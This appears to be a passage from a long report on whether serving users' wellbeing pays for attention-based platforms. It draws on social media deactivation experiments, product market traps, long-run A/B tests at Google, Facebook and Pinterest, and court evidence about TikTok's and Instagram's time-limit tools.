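Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people typically differ. This is about 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy and group training. The improvement appeared in surveys about the past four weeks, but daily text messages asking how people felt at that moment showed no statistically significant change. In *Digital Addiction*, the payments to cut back also improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. The improvement from the limits was smaller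 and not significant.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller effect. The emotional state of people who left Instagram for six weeks improved by 0.041 standard deviations compared with a control group. An exploratory analysis suggests that women under 25 account for the Instagram effect, and people over 35 for the effect of leaving Facebook. The average can therefore understate the benefit to some groups. In the 2018 experiment, too, people who were less happy or had less social contact offline gained more from leaving. But if a product improved the average customer's mood this little, most customers would have trouble noticing and the seller would have trouble proving it.

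Even so, about 80% of the people who left Facebook in 2018 agreed that leaving had been good for them. Nine weeks after the experiment, only 5% of them still had their accounts deactivated. Most had returned, but several weeks after the experiment they reported spending 22% less time on Facebook's phone app than the control group did. Some had deleted the app or looked only at their groups. They seem to have wanted to use Facebook less, and they managed it without buying anything.

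The prices people asked to leave Facebook changed less than their habits. At the start, the median price for leaving for four weeks was $100, and the mean was $180 after the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble Facebook's American users. Before and after those four weeks, the researchers also asked people their price for a second four-week period away. People who had spent the first month away lowered their price by $14 to $18 relative to those who had stayed, a drop of about 14%.

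Without the control group, the prices would have been misleading. As soon as people learned they would get $102 to leave Facebook for the first month, they asked for much more to leave for the second, probably in part because the $102 influenced their answers. If that influence weakened over the month, the true drop is smaller than 14%. After a month without Facebook, people still wanted a good deal of money to leave for another. If they had been badly mistaken about Facebook's value to them, the drop should have been larger.

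Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, especially about their own wellbeing. Allcott and colleagues asked them whether the study had an agenda, and 62% said it had none or that they were unsure. The results were similar among those who thought the researchers wanted to show that Facebook is bad for people. Those who had left Facebook were also more likely to click on a link about tools for limiting social media, which is evidence that doesn't rely on what people reported. A bigger limitation is that the comparison leaves out everyone who asked for $102 or more, including the people who valued Facebook most.

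### When everyone else stays

Those who asked for $100 to leave Facebook may have enjoyed it that much, or they may have dreaded being the only one to leave. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated these motives in experiments with American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram to put a price on leaving for four weeks under different conditions. The average answers were:

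| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Ask for $55 | Ask for $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have offered money to all other participants at the university | Ask for $39 | Ask for $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

People can demand money to leave a product that they would pay to remove for everyone, because being the only one without it is worse than using it. Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value of using an app when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value of not using it. The researchers set the value of not using the app to zero when nobody else uses it. The price for leaving alone measures *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), while the price for everyone leaving measures *u*(1, *X*). For TikTok, the first is $55 and the second is −$24, so *u*(0, *X*)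 must be −$79. The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody at their university used the app, but would be $79 worse off as the only one without it. A researcher who measured only the price for leaving alone would therefore count the app as a $55 gain.

Students who did not use TikTok would pay an average of $65 for others to leave it, fairly close to the $79 implied by users' answers. For Instagram the figures are $39 and $53, but that sample included only 25 non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Users can fall into it even if they have self-control and understand their situation perfectly.

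About 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone on campus to leave the app for a month. Only 46% of Instagram users would, and the median Instagram user would have to be paid to agree. Asked directly, 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without Instagram, but only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok. Some students who would pay for a month's break from TikTok evidently don't want it to disappear.

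The sample probably exaggerates the discontent, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join a study that might require them to leave the platform. Still, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

The researchers also told students that a mass departure would happen if two-thirds of those at their university joined the study, but no university came close, so it never happened. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of a mass departure at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value Instagram's presence on campus more. To check the unusual questions, the researchers asked other students about map apps. Those students wanted money even if everyone had to give up the maps, so the questions alone don't produce negative values.

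The trap limits what a better competitor can do. Among users who stay on Instagram despite preferring a world without it, 76% cited fear of missing out, compared with 40% for TikTok, where a third also mentioned addiction. A healthier alternative to Instagram does little for these students while their friends stay on Instagram. Agreeing to leave together may not work either. Students still asked for $39 or $37 to leave when many others might be leaving too, which suggests each would like to be among the few who remain. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone is better off if all cooperate but each person gains by defecting. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue for restricting features that make people fear being left out, even where platforms compete. The case is much weaker for products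 that people mostly use alone, such as maps and probably most AI assistants.

### Who uses commitment devices

A user who can't get their friends to leave a platform can still restrict their own use. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on a tool for limiting distraction, cites a review of 367 tools for doing this. The main question is whether people keep using them outside experiments.

One Sec, an app that makes people wait briefly before another app opens and lets them change their minds, reduced app openings by 57% over six weeks in a field experiment with 280 people, according to *Before You Scroll Again* (2026). That figure doesn't measure time saved, and many of the openings may have been quick checks. The paper also describes smartwatch prompts that reduced screen time at first but lost some of their effect within two weeks, and people who abandoned tracking tools that did not adapt to their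 lives. *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Roffarello and De Russis, which found that such tools had a "small to medium effect" on time spent on distractions.

Sellers of these tools face a trade-off in how strict to make them. Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, and *SwitchTube* notes that users expect this. But people may delete a tool if they can't get around its limits when they have a good reason, while a limit they can dismiss at once, like those built into most phones, may do little. Allcott and colleagues are using the different waiting times in their experiment to study this trade-off. They suggest that a delay of a few minutes may be enough, because by then the temptation has passed and people can choose more calmly.

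Take-up was much lower in an online game than in *Digital Addiction*. Acland and Chow's 2018 experiment, *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, offered players voluntary limits on their playing time. About 25% used them, and the typical user turned them on about 60% of the time. A quarter of players is a sizable group that a game company could serve cheaply, but it is much too small to force every game to change its design.

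Even high take-up can overstate what people want. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts that penalized them for skipping the gym. Many accepted, and they exercised more, but part of the take-up came from mistaken beliefs and from people who were unsure what the contract was worth to them. A company that counts sign-ups as proof of demand can therefore overestimate it. This is less of a problem for *Digital Addiction*, where people kept renewing their limits for 12 weeks and those who scored higher on addiction were willing to give up more for them.

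An app's own measure of success can also differ from users' long-term outcomes. In *From Distraction to Dedication*, Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell studied a commercial app that rewards students for leaving their phones alone in class. Students who used it concentrated better, attended more classes and were more satisfied with their studies, and their grades seem to have improved. But they also spent less time studying outside class, so part of the gain may have gone into free time. They may have been happy with that exchange, but a count of distraction-free hours would not have shown it.

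Some people pay for apps that limit their screen time. *Screen-Time Blocking Apps*, from the entrepreneurs' trade newsletter Trends.vc, reports that the market for these apps grew even though Apple and Google give similar tools away. It also mentions a field experiment in which compulsory blocking raised people's output while optional blocking had no measurable effect. If that result holds more widely, an employer may benefit more from such a tool than an individual who buys it and can turn it off. Neither finding shows that customers would pay the maker of a distracting app to make it less distracting.

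### Paying for a better-designed app

In *The impact of behavioral design and users' choice on smartphone app usage*, Timko and Adena (2026) compared different versions of a news app made for the experiment. One version had only basic functions, and another had game-like elements, personalized algorithms and tailored notifications, according to *The Cost of Captured Attention*, a summary on 190researchblog. The added features doubled the time people spent on the app. When the researchers explained the features simply and let people adjust them, people spent less time on the app and were willing to pay more for it.

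This result is better evidence of demand for a different product than any price people put on a lock or a month away from an app. Time spent and value to users also moved in opposite directions, as they do in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues when an app becomes harder to put down without becoming better. But willingness to pay rose because people were given control over the features, and some may have kept the ones they liked. It might not rise as much if a company simply removed them all.

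A news app is also a favorable case, because readers lose little if their friends use another one. And because the researchers built the app themselves, it did not have to compete for users with rivals that kept the notifications and games. A publisher considering the same change would need to know whether readers' extra payments would exceed the advertising income lost when they spend less time on the app, and whether readers would still pay when a free alternative is easily available.

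## Companies' long-running tests of whether better service pays

A publisher that wonders whether to drop game-like features from its news app can give the simpler version to some readers at random and compare them with the rest. This is called an A/B test, and large platforms run thousands of them every day. Most end within two weeks, but a better product may take months to pay off. A few platforms have run longer tests on ads, notifications and low-quality content. In several, a change that seemed bad for business in the first weeks turned out to be good for it.

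### How a short test can mislead

Teams at large platforms usually decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for one or two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. To judge their work over 6 to 12 months, they compare ordinary users with a holdout group, which the company keeps on an old version. A holdout group gets none of the changes the company is trying out, so the comparison measures the combined effect of those changes, according to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. To find the long-run effect of a single change, a company can withhold just that change. Facebook also has a group that sees no ads.

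One reason to run longer tests is that people are slow to change how often they open an app, while a rise in clicks can appear on the first day. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from several platforms, says that when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on daily users can have a half-life of about a month, meaning that half of the eventual effect has appeared by then. If the effect builds up from zero at that rate, 29% of it is visible after two weeks and 88% after three months.

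The mix of users can also mislead a company, even if everyone responds to a change immediately. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a change that helps one group of users a lot and slightly harms another group that was more likely to return. In the model, the number of users rises at first and then falls permanently.

In an invented example, a service has 200,000 heavy users, 95% of whom return each week, and 100,000 light users, 50% of whom return. Each week 10,000 heavy users and 50,000 light users join, exactly replacing those who leave. A new feature raises light users' return rate to 55% and lowers heavy users' to 94%.

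| Weeks after launch | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 196,000 | 108,000 | 304,000 |
| 12 | 183,000 | 111,000 | 294,000 |
| 52 | 168,000 | 111,000 | 279,000 |

A two-week test would show the feature adding 4,000 users, but after a year the company has 21,000 fewer users than it would have had without it. The number of light users soon levels off, while the small weekly loss of heavy users keeps adding up.

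Such reversals may not be common. Most participants in *Evaluating for the long term* agreed that the size of an effect often changes after the first few days, but they were not referring to its direction. They disagreed about how often this would change a decision. Reversals can also have causes unrelated to how well a product serves people. Airbnb has found that short tests can show an effect in the wrong direction because of how far ahead guests book. The cases below therefore show that better service can pay off late, but not how often it does.

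### Ads that users learn to ignore

People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness, while people who keep seeing good ads learn to pay more attention to them. Suppose a search engine shows 10% more ads and at first gets 10% more clicks on them. If users then become 12% less willing to click, total clicks end up about 3% lower than before, but a short test would record only the initial increase.

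Running the same test for longer doesn't fully solve the problem, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The direct effect of showing different ads is often much larger than the effect of learning, and it shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the search engine. The researchers therefore show both groups the same ads after the test, so any remaining difference must come from what people saw earlier.

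With this method alone, the researchers would have to wait months for an answer. So they also pick new people at random each day and show them the changed ads for that day only. These people see the same ads as the long-term test group but haven't had time to learn from them. Comparing the two groups each day shows how much the long-term group has learned so far.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, typically for about three months each. Users' willingness to click gradually approached a new level after each change, at a similar speed. The paper attributes this change in users' behavior to the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. Google used these findings to give ad quality more weight in its auctions. It also cut the ad load on mobile search by about half over two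 years. The paper reports that this was good for both users and the business, but gives no revenue figures.

This fits the prediction that longer tests favor lighter ad loads. It also suggests that people learn from disappointing ads within months, which would reduce the harm to naive users in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. But Google's users could respond unusually easily, by ignoring the ads while still using the search engine. That kind of response can discipline a company even if it has no serious rival, but it does little about features that people have trouble resisting, such as endless scrolling.

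### Fewer notifications

Facebook ran a similar test on notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, reports that they sent some users only the few most relevant notifications. One way they chose these was to predict which notifications users would rate five out of five in a survey.

These users visited Facebook less at first. The data scientists suspected that happier users would eventually use it more, so they continued the test for a year. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end the group was using Facebook more than people who received the usual number of notifications. In their view, fewer interruptions led people to open Facebook more often on their own. The post gives no percentages, so the gain may have been tiny. But even if both groups had ended up using Facebook equally, many of the extra notifications would have annoyed users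 without benefiting the company.

Instagram, which Meta also owns, has reduced notifications too. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that scores each notification mainly by how likely the user is to click, then lowers the score if the notification resembles recent ones. Meta says the system significantly reduced the number of daily notifications and raised the share that people click.

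A higher click rate is weak evidence that the change paid off, because dropping notifications that people rarely click raises the rate even if total visits fall. Instagram had a related problem with its daily digests (Meta, 2022). It chose recipients by their predicted clicks, so many digests went to active users, who would often have seen the same posts anyway. Instagram saw a chance to improve the experience by sending these users fewer digests, but it was hard to identify the people who were active only because of the notifications and might become less active without them. Those people might have been glad to use Instagram less, but a company that aims for return visits has no reason to let them.

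### Tabloid videos and clickbait

In 2015 YouTube noticed tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began recommending them less. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. YouTube reports a gain of 0.5% over two and a half months. If YouTube had judged the change after three weeks, it would have had a financial reason to reverse it.

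Facebook ran the opposite test by removing some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, who then saw more content that Facebook considered low-quality. The most important of these terms had limited clickbait and links to "ad farms," websites that exist mainly to show ads. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. This test is useful evidence partly because it became public through leaked documents and a journalist's book. A company that chooses which results to announce may leave out tests where better service lost money.

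In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) offers an explanation based on experience as a data scientist at Facebook and Twitter. Clicks measure immediate appeal, which is a good guide to the quality of jokes and pictures because people can judge them at once. But a misleading headline attracts clicks before readers find out that it is misleading. Readers become more skeptical over time, but they can't always tell which headlines to avoid. A platform that filters these headlines out does something users can't easily do for themselves, and they come back more often. Traditional newspapers had a similar reason to avoid misleading headlines, which would have lost them sales in the long run.

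More recent, shorter tests have had similar results. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, surveyed people about continuing to watch videos after realizing they don't want them. Platforms usually count such viewing as interest. When a video platform with millions of users began treating it differently, the share of people who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%.

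*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest, an app for collecting images and ideas. The company changed its recommendations to favor items that users were likely to save and come back to. Each group in the test had about 12 million people. The change raised the number of active users by 0.1% and time in the app by 0.39%. Saving a recipe is probably a better sign that it is useful than glancing at it, but Pinterest did not check whether users cooked the recipes they saved.

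All these gains are small, and a small company could easily miss them. To detect a rise from 50% to 50.2% in the share of people who return, a standard test needs about a million people in each group. A start-up may therefore gain from serving its users slightly better but be unable to prove the gain to investors.

### What engagement ranking earns

The companies in the cases so far adjusted systems that still rank content mostly by predicted engagement. Platforms have also tested showing the newest posts first instead. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes the best-known test, conducted on consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. Over three months, people with a chronological feed spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

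Other tests found effects in the same direction. On Twitter, a long-running group with chronological feeds saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham estimates that ranking by engagement typically raises the long-run number of daily users by 1% to 9% and time spent by at least 10%. Longer tests don't reverse this result. In Facebook's 2018 test of a mostly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling, so the short test understated the value of engagement ranking.

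Dropping engagement ranking altogether therefore loses a company far more than YouTube or Facebook gained by limiting bad content. A company that did this on its own could expect its users to spend much less time on its service. The experiments that paid people to cut back suggest that users may prefer to spend some of that time elsewhere, but an ad-funded company loses the income either way.

The comparison is less clear as a test of good service against bad because the chronological feeds lost some of the quality filters included in the normal feeds. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram under chronological ranking. A chronological feed can also bury a close friend's news under posts from more frequent posters. Some users probably left because the feed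 had become less useful.

These tests also changed only some people's feeds, while their friends and favorite creators carried on as before. If everyone switched, creators might post different things, or post less. Cunningham expects that use would then drop even more.

Cunningham explains why platforms use both methods. Their executives care most about long-run retention and would give up substantial engagement to increase it, but individual teams pursue short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure. If this is right, part of the harm to users comes from poor measurement, and companies have a financial reason to correct it themselves. Cunningham adds that Facebook was slow to do so because some engineers saw judgments about quality as paternalistic and the company feared accusations of political bias.

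### Worse search results at Google

For about three months in 2020, Google deliberately weakened parts of its search engine to measure what it would lose by serving users worse. The test lowered Google's search quality score, which it calculates with the help of human raters, by one point. For comparison, a Google witness later testified that removing Wikipedia from the results entirely would lower the score by about half a point. Even so, the test was associated with a drop of only 0.66% to 0.99% in search revenue.

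The result became public in *United States v. Google*, the US government's antitrust case over search. In August 2024 the judge cited the result as evidence of monopoly power, because it showed that Google could make its product significantly worse without losing much revenue. Google handled about 89% of general searches and was the default on most phones and browsers. The Google witness warned that larger cuts in quality might drive away disproportionately more users.

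Google's three-month test may also have been too short to measure the full loss. Someone who gets slightly worse results has to notice, suspect that another search engine would do better, and then change a default setting. If that takes a year, the test would have understated the loss. Up to 1% of Google's search revenue is also still a lot of money, so the company had some reason to maintain quality, depending on what that cost.

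In Google's ad studies, users could respond to bad ads by ignoring them, which directly reduced Google's income. Users who got bad search results could respond only by going elsewhere, and few did. A long test can show that poor service loses a company money only if users have a practical way to respond that reduces its income.

### Why people come back

Even a perfect measure of retention would not tell a company whether its product is good for people, because people also return out of habits like those Allcott and colleagues measured. If a company adds autoplay and people get used to watching every evening, a year-long holdout test would show higher retention with autoplay, just as it would show higher retention with better videos. A longer test would not distinguish habit from improvement, because it also gives the habit more time to form. The same problem applies to AI assistants, since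 OpenAI has treated return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Pinterest's recent work shows how pursuing retention can lead back to longer sessions. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an occasional visitor was about to become a regular one. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

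Saving items and following one item to the next predicted this change, but skimming many topics did not after the researchers accounted for how much people usually interacted with what they saw. The median return time was also about 2.7 hours shorter for people whose sessions lasted longer than 20 minutes. Pinterest therefore rewards recommendations that lead to more activity later in the session, including in what the researchers call a "rabbit hole." This evidence is observational, as the researchers acknowledge, so people who love Pinterest may simply stay longer and return sooner. They report that the new system raised engagement and retention in live tests, but these outcomes don't measure whether users were glad of the extra time.

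Some harmful content also improves retention. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait, from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, abuse and extreme partisan politics. Reducing clickbait usually brings people back more often, but reducing sensitive content often makes them return less often. A company guided only by its long-run tests might therefore leave much of the abuse up. Platforms still limit sensitive content, partly from a sense of duty and partly because advertisers, app stores and regulators object to it.

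Companies can look beyond retention by asking users about their experience. YouTube's account of its recommendations describes a problem its engineers know firsthand, staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. The company surveys people about videos they have watched and counts the time as "valued" only if they give four or five stars. It then predicts how everyone else would have answered. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, several platforms reported that at least one of their survey-based predictions was associated with higher long-term retention. This is encouraging for companies that want to satisfy users, but a star rating right after a video measures satisfaction rather than a long-term outcome.

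Platforms have occasionally measured wellbeing directly. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after it changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions. It found no difference in general wellbeing between people with the new ranking and people kept on the old ranking for six months. Changes to ranking tend to move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

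These results don't rule out that ranking affects people's lives. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, leaving Facebook for four weeks improved wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, so one change to the feed would probably do much less. A standard test needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Averages can also hide larger effects on small groups. Most people can ignore a few extra diet videos, but a feed full of them may badly affect someone with an eating disorder.

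## What happened when large platforms added wellbeing features

When companies test ranking changes, users rarely know which version of a feed they have. In 2018, as the Time Well Spent movement was catching on, the big technology companies also began adding tools that users could see, such as time reports, daily limits and reminders to take a break. These tools are a harder test of a company's intentions than better ranking is, because a limit that works reduces use, whereas better ranking may increase it.

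### Settings, reminders and defaults

A tool's effect depends partly on whether people have to find it and how easily they can get past it.

| Tool | Who turns it on | What happens when time is up |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Screen Time (2018) | The user or a parent, in the phone's settings | The phone covers the app, but the user can ignore the limit unless a parent controls the passcode |
| Google's Digital Wellbeing (2018) | The user, in the phone's settings | The phone closes the app for the day, but the user can change the timer |
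| Facebook's and Instagram's time dashboards (2018) | The user, in the app's settings | A reminder appears, and the user can dismiss it |
| YouTube's break reminder (2018) | The user, but on by default for under-18s since 2021 | A reminder appears, and the user can dismiss it |
| Instagram's Take a Break (2021) | The user, but on by default in teen accounts since 2024 | A prompt suggests a pause, and the user can snooze it |
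| TikTok's 60-minute limit (2023) | On by default for under-18s | The user enters a passcode to continue |

Apple sells phones, so it loses little when a customer spends an hour less on Instagram. Google has more to lose because its timers also cover YouTube, which it owns. Meta and TikTok make money from the time their wellbeing tools are supposed to limit.

Few people seem to look for tools to limit their phone use. Few of the Android users whom Allcott and colleagues recruited in 2020 already used such an app, although Google had introduced free timers two years earlier. Some may not have counted a tool built into the phone. Google's timers came without the guidance the researchers gave participants, so the experiment probably overstates what such tools achieve.

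### TikTok's hour for teenagers

TikTok's time limit applied to teenagers automatically. After 60 minutes, they had to enter a passcode, so continuing took an active decision, as KEYT explains. However, they usually didn't need anyone else's permission to continue.

Details of TikTok's own test came out in October 2024 through a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. The prompts reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, which was still 47 minutes above the limit. The limits in the economists' experiment reduced use by far more, but those participants were adults who had chosen their own limits.

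According to the complaint, as reported in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok judged the tool by three measures. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage," and none was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. TikTok also allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if the tool reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. The Manila Bulletin (2024) reports that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the tool on the condition that it had minimal impact on TikTok's "core metrics."

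Kentucky's lawyers chose these quotations to win a case, and TikTok has said the complaint takes outdated documents out of context. The plan to look again after a large drop could be ordinary caution about an unexpected result. The list of measures is harder to explain innocently, because a company that wanted teenagers to spend less time on its app would presumably have included time spent among its measures of success.

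The Nebraska Attorney General's Office, which has also sued TikTok, quotes internal documents that describe young users as having "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively." If TikTok believed this, it had little reason to expect much from a limit that teenagers could lift themselves.

### Instagram's break reminders

Instagram introduced Take a Break reminders in December 2021. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote at the time that more than 90% of teenagers who set them kept them on. The number who had set them became public only in August 2026, when four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California.

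George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, testified that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had turned the tool on and then taken a break. A later review put the figure at 0.2%, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. Michigan Public (2026) cites another internal document, in which 1.8% of teenagers used the feature at one point. The figures probably count different things, since people can turn on a reminder and then ignore it, but they all mean that Mosseri's 90% described a very small share of teenagers.

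Instagram had considered turning the reminders on by default for everyone. Volichenko testified that it decided against this because the trade-off with core metrics was "not desirable." Staff feared large declines in those metrics, which several levels of management would have had to explain to their superiors. This fits Cunningham's account of teams that pursue short-term engagement.

In September 2024 Meta introduced teen accounts, with Take a Break on by default. In 2025 it said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. Mosseri told the court that the early figures were therefore "entirely moot." The default solved the uptake problem, but the 97% figure doesn't show that anyone took more breaks. TikTok's limit was also on by default, and it barely changed how long teenagers spent on the app.

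### Whether low use means that users are content

Explaining the early figures for Meta, Mosseri testified that "most teens didn't want" the tool but that Instagram had gone ahead with it anyway, according to The Jerusalem Post. Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, also pointed out that 0.2% of teenage users is still hundreds of thousands of people. The tool didn't suit everyone, because someone who opens Instagram many times a day for a minute or two would not trigger a reminder.

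This explanation has some merit, since many adults in the economists' experiment were also content with their phone use. But about two-thirds of the participants had at least some interest in time limits, far more than the 1.8% who used Instagram's tool. Unless teenagers are much more content than adults, most of the gap must have another cause. Many teenagers may not have known the tool existed, and others may have seen little use in a reminder they could snooze. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that Take a Break was "designed to fail" and compared it to an airbag that drivers must switch on for every trip.

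The 97% figure is equally poor evidence that teenagers want the restrictions, because users under 16 need a parent's consent to turn them off. Users aged 16 and 17 can turn them off themselves, so their figure would be more informative. A better test would be to ask a random group of teenagers whether they want reminders, with both options equally easy to pick, and to ask them again a month later.

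### Facebook's 2018 feed change

Unlike a reminder, Facebook's January 2018 change altered the product itself. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would show more posts that led friends and family to interact and fewer from businesses and media. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but find that time more valuable, and said this would be good for the business in the long term. Facebook's shares fell 4.47% the next day, according to The Georgia Straight's *Facebook share price falls after Mark Zuckerberg overhauls news feed*.

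Three weeks later, Facebook said that people were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, attributed this to the new emphasis on friends and family. But in its results, Facebook (2018) attributed the fall to changes it had made before the January announcement, in the last quarter of 2017, when it began showing fewer viral videos. The fall was about 5%, which implies that Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users had averaged roughly 43 minutes a day each and now spent about two minutes less.

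The company's advertising revenue was nevertheless 48% higher that quarter than a year earlier. Facebook's finance chief said in the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call* that the average price of an ad had risen 43%, while the number of ads shown had risen only 4%. Zuckerberg argued that people will put up with ads to see something they care about but will skip a viral video if an ad comes with it. If that is right, an ad-funded company can lose the least valuable minutes people spend on it without losing much revenue. But the changes also contributed to a loss of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada, Facebook's first such decline, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*.

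Facebook (2020) reported that its revenue kept growing, from $40.7 billion in 2017 to $55.8 billion in 2018 and $70.7 billion in 2019, but these totals include Instagram. By the end of 2018, the average price of an ad was falling slightly, and the company was growing by showing 34% more ads. MarTech's *Facebook ad revenue tops $16.6 billion, driven by Instagram, Stories* credits much of that increase to Instagram. The company's revenue could therefore grow even if people spent somewhat less time on Facebook, but the totals don't show whether the new feed paid for itself.

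Falling engagement also motivated the feed change, though Zuckerberg had not emphasized it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. One employee said in a training video that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, but also that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

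Facebook's solution was a points system for what it called meaningful social interactions. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted these scores for how close the people were. Before that adjustment, ten long comments in an argument counted as much as 300 likes. The system worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly rose.

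But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it attracted comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained that Facebook was rewarding divisive posts, such as one about white people that drew 16,000 comments. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had lost some of that traffic, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously.

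Outside researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected posts from public pages and groups that more than 1,100 Americans followed. They estimate that politics' share of these posts was 15.5% higher in the year after the change than it would otherwise have been, and 22.1% higher over four years. The share rose because there were fewer posts about other things, while the number of political posts barely changed. The study covers what people could have seen, which may differ from what Facebook showed them. Elections and the pandemic may also explain part of the later increase.

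Facebook defended the change in a memo to staff, saying that research on the benefits of contact with friends and family had "heavily driven" it and that political polarization in the United States had begun decades before social media. Even if both claims are true, they don't show that the points system measured those benefits well, and Facebook had found no improvement in its own wellbeing survey.

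Later, staff proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. Facebook did this for civic and health topics in spring 2020, after the change reduced false content in early tests. But when a team leader proposed going further, Zuckerberg did not want to launch the change if it meant a "material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, according to the leader's notes. In 2018, Facebook had accepted that people would spend less time on it in order to protect daily use and comments, but it was unwilling to sacrifice those to improve the feed.

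### Why companies offer these features

Companies may add wellbeing features because users want them, because journalists are writing about addiction, because regulators and courts threaten penalties, or because advertisers prefer a respectable setting. Each motive should lead a company to behave differently:

- A company responding to users should check whether a tool helps them meet their own goals, and improve it if few people find it.
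- If press coverage is the motive, success means favorable articles, and the company has little reason to follow up once they appear.
- Under legal pressure, the strictest versions should appear where a law or lawsuit demands them, and mostly for minors.
- If advertisers are the motive, companies should promote the features to them and be able to charge more for ads as a result.

TikTok's first measure of success closely fits the explanation that platforms add wellbeing features for good press. The evidence from Instagram suggests legal defence was more of a motive there. When Volichenko raised the low figures, a manager said not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta from coming lawsuits. Instagram also announced a night-time reminder for teenagers a day after damaging court documents became public (Fortune, 2024). Such a feature takes more than a day to build, so the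 timing is better evidence of why Instagram announced it then than of why it decided to build it.

In 2019 Meta tested hiding the number of likes on posts, partly to reduce teenagers' anxiety and partly to improve its reputation, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023). The change made likes matter less to teenagers, but it also reduced revenue and engagement. In 2021 Meta let users choose to hide like counts, which cost it less than hiding them by default would have.

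Mosseri answers such criticism by arguing that one feature is a poor guide to a company's intentions. He testified that Instagram has launched many wellbeing features and tries to improve them over time (Fortune, 2026). On cross-examination, Volichenko agreed that Meta's public statements about Take a Break were accurate, and objected only that the team's goal had not been ambitious enough. Employees can sincerely want a feature to work while their managers value it mainly as a legal defense.

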